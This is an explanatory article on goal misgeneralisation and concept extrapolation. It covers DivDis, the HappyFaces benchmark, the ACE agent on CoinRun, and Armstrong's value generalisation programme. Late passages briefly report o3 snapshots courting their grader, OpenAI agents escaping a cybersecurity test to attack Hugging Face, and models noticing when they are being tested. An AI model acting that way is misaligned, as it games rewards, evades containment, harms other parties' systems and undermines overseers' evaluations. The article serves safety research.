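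He also suggested two ways to relax the rule. Designers can add examples where the feature varies, such as robots labelled as failures, so that the ordinary reward covers it. They can also list features that the agent may change freely. For example, a medical AI trained on healthy people, in whom digestion and brain activity go together, could be allowed to separate the two and concentrate on the brain. Both methods require someone to think of the feature in advance, and he warned that each extra freedom gives the agent more ways to go wrong.

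### Finding rival hypotheses in unlabelled data

Another approach uses new data to find which features that were correlated in training can separate. An agent sees many situations in deployment, and even without labels, these can reveal rival explanations of its training data.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduces a method of this kind called DivDis. Its example is a classifier trained on pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand. DivDis trains one neural network with two or more outputs, called heads, each of which must classify the training pictures correctly. The network also receives unlabelled pictures, including some of cows on sand and camels on grass. Training pushes the heads to give different answers on these, so one head may come to rely on the animal and the other on the background.

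Simply rewarding disagreement would not work. One head could give the opposite of the other's answer on every new picture while using the same feature. DivDis instead makes the answers close to statistically independent, by minimising their mutual information:

$$I(\hat y_1,\hat y_2)=\sum_{\hat y_1,\hat y_2}p(\hat y_1,\hat y_2)\,\ln\frac{p(\hat y_1,\hat y_2)}{p(\hat y_1)\,p(\hat y_2)}$$

If each head labels half of the pictures "cow", the mutual information between the two heads' labels is about 0.69 when they always agree or always disagree, because in both cases one label determines the other. It is 0 when the labels are independent. An optional extra term stops a head from achieving independence by giving every new picture the same label.

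DivDis then finds the unlabelled pictures on which the heads disagree most, and a person labels them to choose between the heads. In the example, a single label for a cow on sand is enough.

The researchers tested this on pictures of waterbirds and landbirds. Every waterbird in the labelled data had water behind it, and every landbird had land. They measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. DivDis reached 82.4%, using 16 labels to choose between two heads. Two networks trained separately reached about 35%, and choosing the better of them with the same kind of labels gave 36%. Both networks had probably learned the easier rule, so neither was a useful alternative to the other. With 4 extra labels, DivDis did better than two standard methods of further training did with 128.

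On photographs of celebrities with a strong but imperfect correlation, DivDis got 55.0% accuracy on the worst group, while a rival method called JTT got 81.1% when researchers tuned it using group labels. Without those labels, JTT fell to 40.6%. DivDis is therefore most useful when the training correlation is complete and nobody has identified the misleading feature.

*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) defines a *spurious ratio*, the share of examples on which a misleading rule gives the right answer. A ratio of 1 means the data can't distinguish the misleading rule from the intended one. With two equally common labels, a ratio of 0.5 means the misleading rule is no better than guessing.

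DivDis works best when this ratio is near 0.5 in the unlabelled data, because the two correct rules are independent only then. Suppose the animal and the background still match in 90% of the new pictures. A perfect animal classifier and a perfect background classifier then have a mutual information of about 0.37, and training will push the heads towards a more independent pair. This limits DivDis, since an agent should ideally notice splintering when exceptions are still rare.

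### HappyFaces

Aligned AI, the company where Armstrong and Gorman worked, designed a benchmark for this harder case. *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* describes HappyFaces, a set of pictures of faces, each with a word written across it. In the labelled pictures, smiling faces always have the word "HAPPY" and other faces always have "SAD". A program trained on them could learn to classify either the expression or the text, and which is correct depends on the program's purpose.

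The program also receives unlabelled pictures, some of which combine a smile with "SAD" or an unsmiling face with "HAPPY". The *mix rate* is the share of unlabelled pictures that conflict in this way. The program must produce two classifiers, one for the expression and one for the word. A third set of pictures, with equal numbers of all four combinations, tests both.

Scores below 0.75 mean little. A program that gets the matching pictures right and guesses on the conflicting ones will be right 75% of the time. A program that produces the same text classifier twice will also score 75%, because it gets 100% on the word and 50% on the expression.

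The benchmark has two targets: the lowest mix rate at which both classifiers exceed 0.9, and the average score for mix rates from 0 to 30%. Aligned AI reported a score of 0.925 at a mix rate of 10%, and an average of 0.903. It had not published its methods at the time. In a related test, the labelled smiling faces had a red bar under them and the labelled frowning faces had a blue bar. Aligned AI's algorithm also separated expression from colour, although colour is much easier for a network to learn than expression.

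A commenter objected that this is really a clustering problem. A program could sort the unlabelled pictures into four groups, use the labelled data to identify two of them, and pair these with the other two in both possible ways to get the two classifiers. The commenter didn't expect this simple method to win, but it relies on information the task provides, namely that there are exactly two features with two values each. An agent in the world would not know how many of its concepts were about to separate.

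Another commenter asked how to stop people from cropping the pictures so that one classifier sees only the word and the other only the face. That would be cheating on the benchmark, though the first commenter pointed out that a customer would want a safety product to include this sort of knowledge. Aligned AI replied that HappyFaces was a toy version of a monitoring tool, which engineers would use alongside their own knowledge to detect and correct splintering in a deployed model.

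Armstrong notes in *Value generalisation Theory of Change* that a large, well-trained modern vision model could probably solve a benchmark of this type because it has already seen enough faces, dogs or tanks. A high score would then be little evidence of how the model handles unfamiliar cases.

### ACE on CoinRun

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied the approach to an agent playing *CoinRun*, using an algorithm they called ACE ("Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation"). As in the experiments by Langosco and colleagues, the coin was away from the right-hand end only in the test levels.

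The ACE agent first trained in the ordinary levels, where it could see which situations earned a reward. It then explored 50 of the test levels without receiving any reward, mostly by moving right, and saved images from the first 50 steps of each. The algorithm compared these images with the training data and produced two hypotheses about the reward. One corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.

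The researchers built two agents from these hypotheses. The cautious one maximised the average of the two. For the other, the algorithm would show a person two images, one scoring highly under each hypothesis, and the person would choose between them. This one bit of information selected the coin as the goal. The agent then trained for 100,000 more steps in the test levels, using its own estimate of the reward. The team tested every agent on 50,000 levels.

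| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Fixed policy of moving or jumping right at random | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, cautious version | 65.42% |
| ACE, after one bit of human feedback | 71.70% |

An agent that always heads right gets more than half of the coins by accident, so the gain over that baseline matters more than the raw score. The standard agent gained 3.63 percentage points, perhaps only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. The cautious version gained 9.92 points, and the version with feedback gained 16.20. With 50,000 test levels, luck in the choice of levels would change each figure by only a few tenths of a point. In one level, the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it, while the ACE agent went back for the coin.

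The cautious agent is less cautious than the robot in Inverse Reward Design because it maximises the average rather than the worst case. Maximising the average works when one policy can achieve both goals, but if the goals were mutually exclusive, the agent could abandon one of them completely.

The result is good evidence that unlabelled experience and one answer can correct a misgeneralised goal, but it has important limits. ACE is proprietary, and the paper doesn't explain how it produces the hypotheses, so other researchers can't check or repeat that step. The test covers one simple game with one pair of goals. The paper also gives a single figure for each agent, without showing how much results vary between training runs.

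The comparison isn't entirely even either, because only the ACE agent trained further in the test levels. That extra training was tiny compared with the standard agent's 200 million steps, and familiarity with the levels alone is unlikely to explain the ACE agent's return to the coin. A fairer control would give the standard agent the same extra steps with a reward for going right.

The paper also doesn't compare ACE with an agent trained on the true reward in the test levels, so we can't tell how close ACE came to the best possible result. ACE achieved about 83% of the available gain over the fixed policy if such an agent would get the coin in 75% of levels, but only 36% if it would get the coin every time.

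Varied training also helps in CoinRun, but someone has to think of moving the coin before deployment. ACE's main advantage is that it doesn't require this foresight. However, the agent has to spend time in the new situation before it learns its goal. That is harmless in a platform game, but it would be less acceptable if the first 50 situations involved treating patients or running power stations.

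### The value generalisation programme

Armstrong's 2026 programme aims to build these abilities into much more general systems. He distinguishes three ways in which a system can extend its values. In naive generalisation, it applies its existing categories and hopes for the best. In guided generalisation, people keep correcting it. In explicit generalisation, which he wants to build, the system extends its concepts by a deliberate process and uses the result as its goal. The programme has three stages:

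1. The AI recognises that a situation is unfamiliar in a way that affects its values, and stops.
2. It works out which concepts matter there, so that it can ask a person a useful question.
3. It reaches a good decision, criticises and improves it, and needs less and less help.

Each stage would be useful without the next. An agent that reliably stopped at the right moment would be safer than one that continued, even if it didn't know what to do next. Armstrong eventually hopes for a "pre-aligned" AI, whose moral concepts are tied to its factual ones and improve with them. For example, a swindler might at first get the AI's help with phishing emails by calling them marketing. Once the AI had learned enough about the world to recognise that real people were losing money, it would refuse. To keep getting help, the swindler would have to stop the AI from learning, a restriction that honest users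 wouldn't need.

*Value generalisation Theory of Change* acknowledges that the programme would also increase AI capabilities, which is a serious drawback. To extend "smiling" to "happiness", a system has to learn which features of the world go together, which can separate, and how to change them. The same skill would help it pursue any other goal. Armstrong doesn't expect capability gains to improve value generalisation in turn, because a system can understand the world better without adopting what people value.

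He concludes that researchers should start early, while models are weaker and easier to control. He prefers a company to an academic project because a company can keep dangerous methods secret. An independent ethics board would own the intellectual property and could block its use. He concedes that this power would have little effect if the staff could move to a partner organisation, as he thinks OpenAI's history shows. So the board could also order the company to give up its dangerous research and make money from safer by-products.

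The plan's secrecy conflicts with its promise of public benchmarks and methods that other safety researchers can use. For example, three years after ACE's CoinRun result, Armstrong still cites his earlier successes as grounds for confidence, but outsiders can't tell from the paper why the method worked or whether it would scale.

One commenter guessed that Armstrong's research would involve training models on transcripts of people reasoning about new moral problems. Armstrong said that it wouldn't and that he wouldn't share all the details. He thinks people notice that something is wrong without reasoning in words, and he cited research on human expertise by Klein and others. Another commenter asked how anyone would verify that a pre-aligned AI was following its moral goals. Armstrong answered that this would follow from its design, given a good theory of generalisation and an algorithm that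 implements it. Nobody has that theory yet, so his answer describes an aim more than it resolves the question.

A third commenter thought that much of the ability already exists. Language models learn from so much human writing that their values should extend to about as many situations as human values do, with uncertainty where people would be uncertain. On this view, developers mainly need to avoid damaging those values in later training. The snapshots of o3 that became more responsive to their grader suggest that such damage can happen. This supports the commenter's account of the risk, but it also means that good initial values aren't enough.

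### Do language models lack strong generalisation?

Armstrong also claims that "strong generalisation" is uniquely human, and that current language models lack it and will probably never develop it. He means the mix of abilities that lets people plan and act in new situations without losing track of what is going on. In his view, models do well on benchmarks because their developers keep adding data and corrections, and new failures appear after every patch.

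One of Armstrong's examples adapts the story in which Plato supposedly defined a human as a featherless biped and Diogenes held up a plucked chicken. Armstrong gave Claude Fable 5 a disguised version in which a listener grabs "one of his fellows", who is small, pale and a bit stupid, and denies that the fellow is human. The model defended the fellow's humanity and recognised the similarity to the story, but didn't raise the possibility that the fellow might be a chicken.

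This is weak evidence because it is a single prompt, which Armstrong admits was misleading, and he reports no test of how people answer it. Many readers would also assume that a listener's fellow was human. A commenter added that someone at the scene would see the chicken, while the model had only a few words. Armstrong replied that a program that described scenes would fix this case but fail in others, as the programs in self-driving cars do. He also noted that each side can read the steady progress of AI as confirming its own view.

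In 2026, AI systems proved long-standing conjectures, which they could not have done by repeating proofs in their training data. This is strong evidence against the broad claim. Mathematics is a special case, though, because its concepts have exact definitions that don't splinter during a proof.

There is also evidence from less tidy settings. The OpenAI agents that escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face made and carried out plans in an environment nobody had prepared for them. Models also increasingly recognise when a scenario is a test, so they can sometimes tell that a situation isn't what its description suggests. This is close to the skill Armstrong found missing in the chicken example.

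A narrower version of the claim is better supported, that skills can carry over to a new setting when the intended values don't. The agents that attacked Hugging Face applied their skills in a new setting, but not the respect for other people's systems that their developers wanted. Some alignment training does carry over to new situations, as the experiments with ethical advice showed, but developers can't yet predict when it will. Another commenter argued that people exaggerate how much worse models are than humans at generalising, and that general skill doesn't automatically bring good values. Armstrong agreed with the second point.

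He says the programme doesn't depend on the broad claim. If models already generalise well, or soon will, his research would add less to their capabilities than he feared, because they would gain those capabilities anyway. But there would also be less time for the research, since he wants a method for extending values in place before models become very good at everything else.
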